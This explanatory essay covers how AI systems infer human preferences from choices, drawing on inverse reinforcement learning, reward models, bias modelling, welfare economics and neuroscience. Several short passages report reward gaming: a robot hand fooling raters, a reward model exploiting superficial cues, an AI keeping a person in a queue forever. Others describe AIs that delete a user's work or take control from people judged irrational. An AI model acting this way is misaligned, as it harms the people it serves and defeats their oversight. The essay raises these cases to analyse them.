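Even unlimited data from Ana's kitchen would fit several reward functions. Adding the same amount to the rewards for crisps and fruit doesn't change the predicted choices, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Doubling both rewards while halving β doesn't change them either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a person whose choices are noisier or more consistent than the observer assumed looks exactly like one with a rescaled reward function.

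This hardly matters if the AI serves Ana alone, since crisps still score higher, but it matters a great deal if she has a flatmate and the AI has to weigh her 1.39 against the flatmate's preference for fruit. The observer also needs the noise to estimate how strong a preference is. If Ana had eaten crisps on all ten evenings, the best-fitting difference would be infinite.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Suppose Ana can either stay in and eat fruit, or walk to a shop and then eat crisps. Let γ be 0.9.

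| | Ana wants the crisps | Ana wants the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the walk | 0 | 9 |
| Reward for then eating the crisps | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the whole trip | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Reward for staying in with fruit | 5 | 5 |

She makes the same choices in both columns. In general, an observer can assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

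R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, Φ is 10 once Ana has the crisps in her hand and 0 otherwise. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a journey with the same structure to show how shaping moves reward from one step to another without changing the total.

Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case in which an observer fits any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Ana's rewards would be −0.22 for crisps and −1.61 for fruit, which again differ by 1.39. For a single choice with no later consequences, these rewards are correct up to a constant. In a longer sequence, they count all of an action's later consequences as if they were part of the reward for the action itself.

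Shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays fixed, because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for noisy choosers in one fixed environment, the only other ambiguity is in the rewards for situations that never come up. Those rewards could be anything, which is another reason we can infer so little from choices about preferences in emergencies.

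But an AI assistant changes the environment. If it could have crisps delivered, it would do so under the first column but have no reason to under the second. Fu and colleagues (2018) showed how much this can matter by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. The robot failed completely when the training method had inferred a reward tied to the original body, but it learned to crawl when the method was designed to separate the underlying reward from the shaping.

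Observing someone in more than one environment can remove much of the ambiguity. On a day when Ana knows the shop has sold out of crisps, she will probably stay in if she wants crisps and go out if she wants the walk. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that behaviour in two environments that work differently enough identifies the reward function up to a constant, given the discount rate and the level of noise. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are not enough. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward, the behaviour in both environments will also fit the wrong reward.

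An observer who can choose the environments can learn even more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if the observer can choose where each action leads, a few experiments are enough to recover the reward as fully as theoretically possible. For example, the AI might have crisps delivered and see whether Ana still goes out.

Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer tries. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for cases where part of the world, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. Ana may love sunny evenings, but if nothing she does affects the sunshine, her choices need not reveal this preference.

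### Raters' clicks as choices

Developers use the same model of choice to train chatbots on human comparisons. A rater sees two answers to a prompt and clicks on the better one. The developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the clicks, and then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. The scores predict clicks through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

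P(first answer preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β set to 1. If eight of ten raters choose the same answer, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 4, as it was for Ana's crisps and fruit.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. When the two answers' scores differ by 1.39, this quantity is 0.22 if the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.61 if the rater picks the other, so training changes the scores much more after an unexpected choice.

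A click therefore counts as a choice, even though the developers asked for a judgement. The analogy with Ana is imperfect because she has to eat what she picks, whereas a rater may never use the answer. Whether such choices predict what people want better than their words do is a separate, experimental question.

Some limits of IRL also apply to reward models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt, because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the loss. A poem that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than a recipe that scores 2 on another. The scores can also depend on the wrong features. The reward model in *Patterning in Practice* had learned to exploit superficial cues that predicted the chosen answer in the training data.

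*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows why collecting more clicks may not help. It models the log-odds of a click as the rater's attention times the real difference in quality, plus a default that favours one answer for other reasons. If 80 per cent of raters click on the longer of two answers, the log-odds are 1.39. Assuming full attention, the longer answer might be better by 1.39 with no default, or worse by 0.5 with a default of 1.89 in favour of length. Both explanations predict the same clicks, and the paper proves that neither a larger reward model nor more data of the same kind can distinguish them.

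### When the person knows the AI is learning

In standard IRL, a machine observes a person who acts without regard to it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person and the machine as players in a game with a shared reward function that only the person knows. This gives the machine a reason to learn the function and the person a reason to help.

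"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" studies games in which a person and an AI both try to satisfy the person's preferences, which the AI doesn't know at first. It proves that acting as they would alone is generally not the person's best strategy. Suppose Ana knows that the AI will use this evening's snack to decide what to order for the month. She feels like crisps tonight, but she wants some fruit in the house on most other days, and the AI has never seen her eat any. She might do better to take the fruit. The best strategies in these games include teaching by the person and active learning by the AI, which may ask a question or set up an informative choice.

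When a person chooses in order to teach, an AI that recognises this can learn more from each choice, but an AI that takes the choice at face value will be misled. An AI using standard IRL would assume Ana chose the piece of fruit because she felt like eating it that evening. The game also requires the person to know the reward function, so it does not help with someone who is unsure what they want.

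### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

So far the observer has had the right model of how Ana chooses. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model is slightly off. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank every policy in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart.

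A wrong β does no damage on this measure, because it only rescales the reward. But Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the discount rate can produce a large distance, of 0.5 or more. Their result holds for the standard models in any environment where actions make a difference.

The trip to the shop shows how that can happen. Suppose Ana's discount rate is 0.89 and she gets a reward of 10 from the crisps and nothing from the walk, so the trip is worth 8.9 to her. If the AI assumes a discount rate of 0.90, it could explain her behaviour perfectly with a reward of −891.1 for the walk and 1,000 for the crisps, since −891.1 + 0.90 × 1,000 is also 8.9. But at Ana's real discount rate, those rewards make the trip worth −1.1. The fruit is worth 5 to her, so the error of 0.01 in the discount rate has reversed the order of the two options.

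It is implausible that Ana hates the walk that much, but the theorem concerns the worst case, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that limiting the AI to plausible reward functions might avoid some of the problem. However, the plausible set would have to include the true reward function, so the AI would need to know in advance roughly what people want.

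The same result holds for errors about what actions lead to. In one example, an agent on a slippery grid sometimes slides diagonally instead of going straight. Two reward functions can make exactly the same moves best on this grid, even though on a dry grid one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. An AI that is wrong about the slipperiness can't tell which reward function the agent has.

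Small errors in the record of behaviour can matter too. If Ana chose crisps 51 per cent of the time, the difference in reward would be 0.04 in favour of crisps, and at 49 per cent, 0.04 in favour of fruit. A hundred evenings could easily be too few to tell which she prefers. When the difference is that small, a mistake about one snack would do her little harm. But Skalse and Abate show that ruling out small reward functions does not restore the guarantee, because a reward function can contain large amounts that nearly cancel out, as the 1,000 and −891.1 do, so that a small remainder determines the ranking.

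These proofs do not show how often such failures happen. Some evidence comes from Chan and colleagues, who tested IRL with a range of models from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate's longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Chan's team found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. This is more encouraging than the worst case, and it means better models of human choice are worth having even if none will ever be exact.

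*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) proves a more favourable theorem for a demonstrator who behaves as if they had the same slightly wrong reward function in every environment. The inferred reward then works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual error from limited data. This covers Ana if she slightly overrates crisps wherever she is. It doesn't cover every error in the AI's assumptions about her discount rate or what she expects her actions to do, since those errors need not look like a small change in reward.

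People's choices also change as they learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that even work that models human mistakes usually assumes a fixed policy. If Ana has just started buying fruit and is still finding out which kinds she likes, her early choices reflect guesses. An AI that gave the first month the same weight as the sixth could conclude that she likes pears, when she had tried them twice and stopped buying them.

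## Separating what people want from how they err

Suppose Ana keeps her crisps on the kitchen table and her fruit in a drawer. If the sight of food makes people more likely to eat it, the position of the packet may account for some of her eight evenings of crisps. An AI could allow for this by adding a pull to the noisy-choice model. The pull is a number that raises the odds of crisps whenever they are in view, without making them worth any more to her:

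ln(P(crisps) / P(fruit)) = β × (R(crisps) − R(fruit)) + pull

If β is 1 and there is no pull, Ana's choices imply that she values crisps 1.39 more than fruit. If the pull is 2 instead, the difference is 1.39 − 2, or about −0.61, so her choices on the same ten evenings imply that she prefers fruit.

The AI could test for a pull by moving the crisps into the drawer. If the pull is 2, Ana should then choose fruit about 65 per cent of the time. But that result would show only that seeing the crisps affects what she eats, not that it leads her into error. She may simply enjoy crisps more when they have been sitting in front of her. If so, crisps are worth 1.39 more to her than fruit when the crisps are on the table and 0.61 less when they are in the drawer, and the AI should leave them on the table. Both accounts predict the same choices in every arrangement of the kitchen, and differ only on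 whether the 2 units are part of what Ana wants or part of how she errs.

### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They model a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair fits the person if p(R) equals the observed policy π. They also assume complete black-box access, so the observer already knows π and would learn nothing by watching for longer.

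Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns π for every reward function. An observer could therefore claim that Ana cares only about clean drains, and that her planner makes her eat snacks regardless.

Watching Ana in more environments helped with the ambiguities in the basic IRL model, but it doesn't help here, because π already covers every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be the case.

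A second result concerns how badly an AI could do. The regret of a policy is the value that the best policy would have achieved under the true reward function, minus the value that the policy did achieve. For any policy π that the AI might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the AI must serve either crisps or fruit. Its regret is largest, at 2, when it serves the food worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the AI tosses a coin to choose, its expected regret in that case is 1, and no other rule guarantees less.

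Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for an AI that receives a corrupted reward signal. In 2018, a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper thought that extending the bound to human preferences took little work, and that the paper's main contribution was its result about simplicity.

### Why the simplest explanation may be a bad one

A planner that ignores its reward function looks like a cheat, which scientists normally avoid by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the observed behavior.

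Suppose Ana's policy is to eat fruit after a run and crisps on all other evenings. At least three degenerate pairs fit it.

| Planner | Reward function | What an AI serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows Ana's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever her policy picks, 0 for anything else | Preserve all her habits, since she never errs |
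| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever her policy picks, 0 for anything else | Stop her doing what she does, since she always errs |

Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for any pair that fits Ana into a program for her policy. So no program for such a pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. Each degenerate pair can be written as that shortest program plus a few lines, such as "return 1 if this is the action, otherwise 0", so all three are close to the minimum length.

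Simplicity also does not rule out a pair with the reward reversed. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. If a sensible model represents Ana as pursuing what she likes with occasional lapses, the reversed model represents her as pursuing what she dislikes, with lapses on the same evenings. A program that searches for the lowest number can be as short as one that searches for the highest, so a preference for short programs hardly favours either model.

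The reversed reading is sometimes plausible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both explain the call.

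Someone who could read Alice's algorithm might see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, if the names of its parts meant what they seemed to mean. In practice, people would look at how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret one another this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

All of this depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages. Translating between two given languages changes a program's length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple steps such as negating a planner add little length. There is no settled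 definition of a reasonable language, and the same NeurIPS referee complained that an earlier version of the theorem showed little if the permitted extra length was large. The restriction still seems mild, because anyone designing a language to favour the sensible pair would have to know which pair that was, and the language would then contain the normative assumption.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. An appendix shows that the indifferent pair remains as simple as before when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. The same is true of the other two pairs if planners have access to the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could avoid this restriction by using the indifferent pair for some situations and the greedy pair for the rest.

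### Is the sensible pair really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate pairs. If so, an AI that favors the simplest pair would not choose the sensible one. One of their reasons is that a sensible pair has to contain detailed information about human error, which the degenerate pairs do not contain. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong this bias is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

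Their other reasons are that judgements of rationality vary, and that centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple method for separating wants from errors. Americans and Indians give systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument, and the order of questions can change how they describe their own values.

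One objection is that this shows only that the sensible pair is complex. Ana's policy is complex too, and the shortest way to describe it might be to write down her real wants and her real planner, then run the planner on the wants. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. The argument would also seem to make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept, because a physicist could describe the whole history of the universe as its "initial conditions" and add laws that do nothing.

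This is a good reason to treat the conjecture as open. But it doesn't rule out the reversed pair, which is about as short as the sensible one whether or not the conjecture is true. The objection also depends on evolution and learning having built a brain in which wants and planning are separate parts, which isn't obvious.

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. In Ana's case, one such assumption might be that seeing a packet is no reason to want what is in it. Several lines of research can be read as attempts to find out how few of these assumptions an AI needs.

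### Building in a known bias

The most direct approach is to tell the AI which mistakes people make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. If a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. But $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, beats $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. Someone who discounts like this will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when the thirtieth day comes.

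In the model, naive people don't foresee such changes of mind, while sophisticated people do. In one example, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the shop was nearer to where she started, so she would probably have gone there if she had wanted a doughnut all along. According to the model, either she chooses very erratically or she is naive and prefers the café, though not by enough to resist the doughnuts once she was close. Another woman takes a longer route that avoids the shop, which suggests that she expected to be tempted.

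The second woman's detour shows that doughnuts tempt her and that she would rather not give in. Someone immune to temptation would have walked directly to the café, showing only that they liked it. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues more generally that irrationality can help reward inference as well as hinder it.

The normative assumption is that the value people assign before discounting is what they want, and that the extra weight they give to the present is an error. Many people would accept this about a smoker who wishes to quit, but it is less obvious for someone who enjoys doughnuts and rarely regrets them. The model was tested on whether it agreed with human judges, so the test also relied on their idea of temptation. Their explanations depended on what they already knew about the person. The 120 people who had already seen each woman go to the café twice rated temptation as the best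 explanation of both walks. Smaller groups who had not seen those visits were more likely to explain the walks by false beliefs or by a taste for one particular shop.

Knowing the form of a person's bias may not be enough to find their reward function. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that if someone discounts non-exponentially, for example hyperbolically, their behaviour does not reveal enough about their reward function to determine their best policy. The café experiments do not conflict with this, because they involve only a few places to eat and produce probabilities instead of a single answer.

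### Learning the bias from data

An AI that assumes the wrong bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. But an AI that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so they could write it again.

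Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids in search of reward. Some planned perfectly, some gave in to temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead and some misjudged risks, and each kind came with and without random noise. They modeled the planner with a neural network, inferred a reward function from the demonstrations, planned the best route for that function, and measured how much of the maximum true reward the route earned.

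| How the AI got its planner | Share of the maximum reward, average over all demonstrators | Correct predictions of a perfect planner's moves in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% | 61% |
| Assumed noisy but unbiased planning | 80% | 60% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learned it, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learned it, with no such starting point | 3% | 72% |

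The last row comes close to demonstrating the theorem experimentally. The AI that was free to choose any planner predicted behaviour best, but the reward function it inferred was almost worthless. An AI can therefore accurately predict what people do without having found what they want.

The two successful methods for learning the planner both assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One also needs some tasks for which somebody has told the AI what the person wants. The other also assumes that people are close to optimal, which rules out the reversed reward.

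The idea that people mostly get what they want is probably the easiest normative assumption in this literature to accept, but it favours treating habits as preferences. If Ana really prefers fruit by 0.61, she makes the worse choice on eight evenings out of ten, and an AI that assumed she was nearly optimal would be slow to infer that preference. The assumption works less well where mistakes are both large and frequent, which is where an AI would have most to offer.

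Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their own results. The neural network planned only approximately, which lost more reward than learning the bias gained. An exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward from a perfect demonstrator and 96 per cent from one who naively gave in to temptation, while the learned planners recovered 92 per cent or less. But the exact planner recovered under 9 per cent from an unbiased demonstrator who made random mistakes. Better networks would narrow the gap between the learned and exact planners. The experiments also involved no people, whose biases may differ between tasks.

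### Copying how people decide

A model of someone's choices can also be built to resemble how they think. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies people deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. Its model first simplifies each fact about a patient, for example by treating the number of dependants as either "none" or "some", and then combines the simplified facts into a choice.

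In two studies with 15 and 40 participants, the model predicted 90 per cent of choices. Logistic regression, a standard method that weights and adds the facts, predicted 90 and 89 per cent. The new model's advantage is that it shows how a person might have reached a decision. For one participant, it captured two patterns that logistic regression missed. Having one dependant instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and the years of life a patient stood to gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants.

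These rules could be values or shortcuts. The participant may believe that one dependant creates as much obligation as several, or may just have found it tiring to compare numbers. The model treats the rule as part of what an AI should reproduce, so its normative assumption is that a person's way of deciding has authority as well as their reasons. There are exceptions, such as the axiom that the order in which the two patients appear makes no difference, which Cousins and colleagues describe as prescriptive. The model therefore counts it as a mistake to favour whichever patient came first, but not to ignore the second and third dependants. A person can at least read the rules and object to them, which is harder with a neural network.

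### Correcting for what raters believe

Developers who train AI systems on human ratings face a related problem, because raters can be wrong about what the system did. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was in front of the ball and only appeared to be holding it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. The approval is then evidence that grasping is good, and the AI isn't rewarded for holding its hand in front of the ball.

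In their model, a rater thinks in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and each feature ω has a worth R(ω). The true value of an episode and the rating it receives are

value = sum over features of (actual strength of ω) × R(ω)

rating = sum over features of (strength of ω that the rater believes in) × R(ω)

If the AI knows the beliefs, it can solve the second equation for the worth of each feature and put the answers into the first. Sometimes several answers fit. Suppose Ana rates an order of pears at 8 because she believes they are ripe and locally grown, and she never believes one without the other. The AI can infer from her ratings that the two features are worth 8 together, but not how to divide the 8 between them. This does no harm unless the AI can buy pears with only one of the features, such as ripe pears from abroad. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears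 if the rater's beliefs about the things they see cover, in a precise linear sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

The normative assumption is that raters err only in what they believe, not in how they evaluate it. This is reasonable for the robot hand, but it would not help with a rater who saw everything correctly and still preferred flattering answers. The method also needs a model of the rater's beliefs, and nobody has a complete list of the features people think in.

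Lang and Forré suggest that a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, could supply the missing features. They show that a model with different features can replace the true one if some linear translation between the two is consistent with the rater's beliefs. They were encouraged by work on sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal activity linearly onto concepts people can interpret. No experiment has yet tested the proposal.

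A more ambitious hope is that any capable learner will share people's most useful abstractions, including the concepts of wanting something and making a mistake, so that designers would only have to point to them. This is plausible for "ripe" and "pear" but less so for "mistake", because people disagree about which choices are mistakes, and a good predictor of people would have to represent that disagreement without resolving it. Even if the concepts were perfectly shared, designers would still be making the normative assumption that an AI should serve what people ordinarily call a preference.

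### Mistaking means for ends

A learned reward function can also be wrong when people make no mistakes. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an assistant that sees a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes how the vegetables taste, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

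When people judge a short clip of behaviour, they also think about what it will lead to, but the standard way of learning from comparisons assumes they judge only the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people look ahead in this way, the learned reward for a state will be its total value, including everything expected to follow from it. The proof assumes unlimited data, and comparisons that connect all the states and are each between two single steps from the same starting point. The AI will then treat promising situations as good in themselves.

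An example with the same structure as theirs shows why this matters. Suppose Ana waits 98 days on average for a chance to eat at her favourite restaurant. She then queues for a day, which has a value of −1 to her, and spends a day enjoying the meal, which has a value of 100. Then the wait begins again. Each cycle has a total value of 99 and lasts 100 days on average, which gives 0.99 a day.

Now suppose the AI has learned a reward of 5 for queueing, because people in queues are usually about to get something they want. Under this reward, the cycle earns 1.05 a day, but staying in the queue forever earns 5. The AI would keep Ana in the queue, where she loses 1 every day and never eats. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into reward produces this worst possible outcome if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

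Potential-based shaping also moves reward from ends to means, but it is harmless in a fixed environment. It subtracts the credit for a state when the person leaves it, so nobody can accumulate credit by standing still. A learned reward that mixes in value instead adds the credit again on every step.

The theorem covers only this one small example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some promising but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. They acknowledge, however, that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their definition of mixing exactly. To avoid the error, an AI would need to know how far ahead people look when they compare two clips. That is a fact about the planner, which the AI cannot learn from the comparisons alone.

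### The same problem in welfare economics

Economists also face this difficulty when they try to measure how well off people are. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare from choices without assuming that people are consistent. Their rule ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose Ana always chooses crisps over fruit when the crisps are on the table, but always chooses fruit when the crisps are in the drawer. The rule then ranks neither above the other.

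Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If the economist discards the evenings with crisps on the table, fruit ranks first, and if the economist discards the other evenings, crisps do. This approach makes the normative assumption visible, since someone has to state which evenings don't count. But when nobody can justify discarding any choices, it may give little guidance to an AI that still has to order the food.

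Many behavioural economists go further and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell explains every mistake, but nobody gives a psychological account of the agent inside. The planner-reward pair has much the same structure, with R as the agent's goals and p as the shell.

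Infante and colleagues give examples in which people are plainly inconsistent but it is unclear which choice is the mistake. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Infante and colleagues see no reason why the time of choosing should matter, but they don't think this shows whether an apple or a Mars bar is the rational choice.

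A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais shows that even a precise theory of rationality can leave open which of a person's choices is the mistake. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 removed from both options. It does not specify which of the two choices to change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the puzzle as evidence that people disagree about what rationality requires.

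Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. When energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. There is no such objective ranking for apples and Mars bars.

Defenders of purification have tried to avoid assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* appeals to structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). On this view, an economist can ask which preferences would make Ana coherent without supposing that a coherent Ana exists inside her. The mug and the snacks remain a problem because there is usually more than one way to become coherent. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that approaches differ mainly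 in how they get from behaviour to the preferences that count. Some require those preferences to be independent of context, while others defer to the consumer.

If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no true pair (p, R) for an AI to discover. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* offers a way to keep the model anyway. It suggests that attributing preferences to someone means taking a stance towards them, much as Dennett proposed, but to satisfy their preferences rather than to predict their behavior.

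The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler describe a cafeteria director who knows that customers take whatever is most prominent, and so cannot avoid influencing what they eat. The AI in Ana's kitchen is in the same position when it decides where to put the crisps. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves R badly. If the sight of crisps is a bias, leaving them on the table overrides Ana's preferences. If she enjoys them more for having seen them, hiding them deprives her of a treat she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that an AI that tries to maximise R will have a reason to take control away from anyone it models as irrational. If the AI had the wrong planner for Ana, it would take control from her to give her something she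 does not want.

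## Looking for preferences in the brain

Ana's choices fit two accounts. Either she prefers crisps, or the sight of the packet leads her to eat them when she would rather have fruit. Her brain might show which is right, and researchers have proposed two ways of using it. One is to decode value signals from her brain while she looks at the food. The other is to work out the reward function she was born with, from which her brain learned what to value, and to make the AI serve that function.

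### Neurons that track the value of juice

The most detailed evidence of value signals comes from monkeys. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* explains that researchers in such experiments infer the relative values of the juices from the monkey's choices, then use those values to interpret the neurons. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, then a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple, and the researchers can place every offer on a single scale.

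The recordings revealed three groups of neurons. Suppose the monkey can have one drop of grape juice or two of apple, and takes the grape. "Offer value" cells for apple fire according to the two drops' value, even though the monkey turns them down. "Chosen juice" cells signal that it took grape. "Chosen value" cells fire according to the value of what it took, so they would respond about as strongly if it had taken three drops of apple. Since these groups encode both the decision's inputs and its outcome, researchers suspected that the comparison takes place in the orbitofrontal cortex.

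Neurons can track value without affecting the choice. In 2020 Ballesta and colleagues tested for causation by passing electric current through the region while monkeys were choosing. Depending on how they applied it, the current biased the monkeys' choices or disrupted them. A later study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison of offers without altering their values. In the noisy-choice model, the monkey still trades one drop of grape for three of apple, but β falls.

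Experiments on rats have given conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex, having earlier switched off the outer part. Neither changed how the rats chose between goods. The method did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward takes more work than the last, so it was not simply too weak. But in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), Gore, Hernandez and colleagues found that rats needed activity in both the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected region, the striatum, to make economic decisions.

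To study preferences in the human brain, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the firing of neurons. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, cite reviews covering more than 200 datasets. These reviews link activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum to every established economic measure of how much people value things. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that overlapping regions respond to money, pleasant smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at an attractive face.

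### Predicting snack choices from a scan

A correlation across many people does not mean a scan can reveal what one person wants. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, used snacks to test whether it can. Their volunteers fasted for four hours, then lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of 100 snacks, each shown three times. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack, but not that they would be asked to choose between snacks. After the scan, the experimenters surprised them with a series of pairs and asked which snack they preferred in each. The volunteers had a chance of receiving one of their choices, so their answers had consequences.

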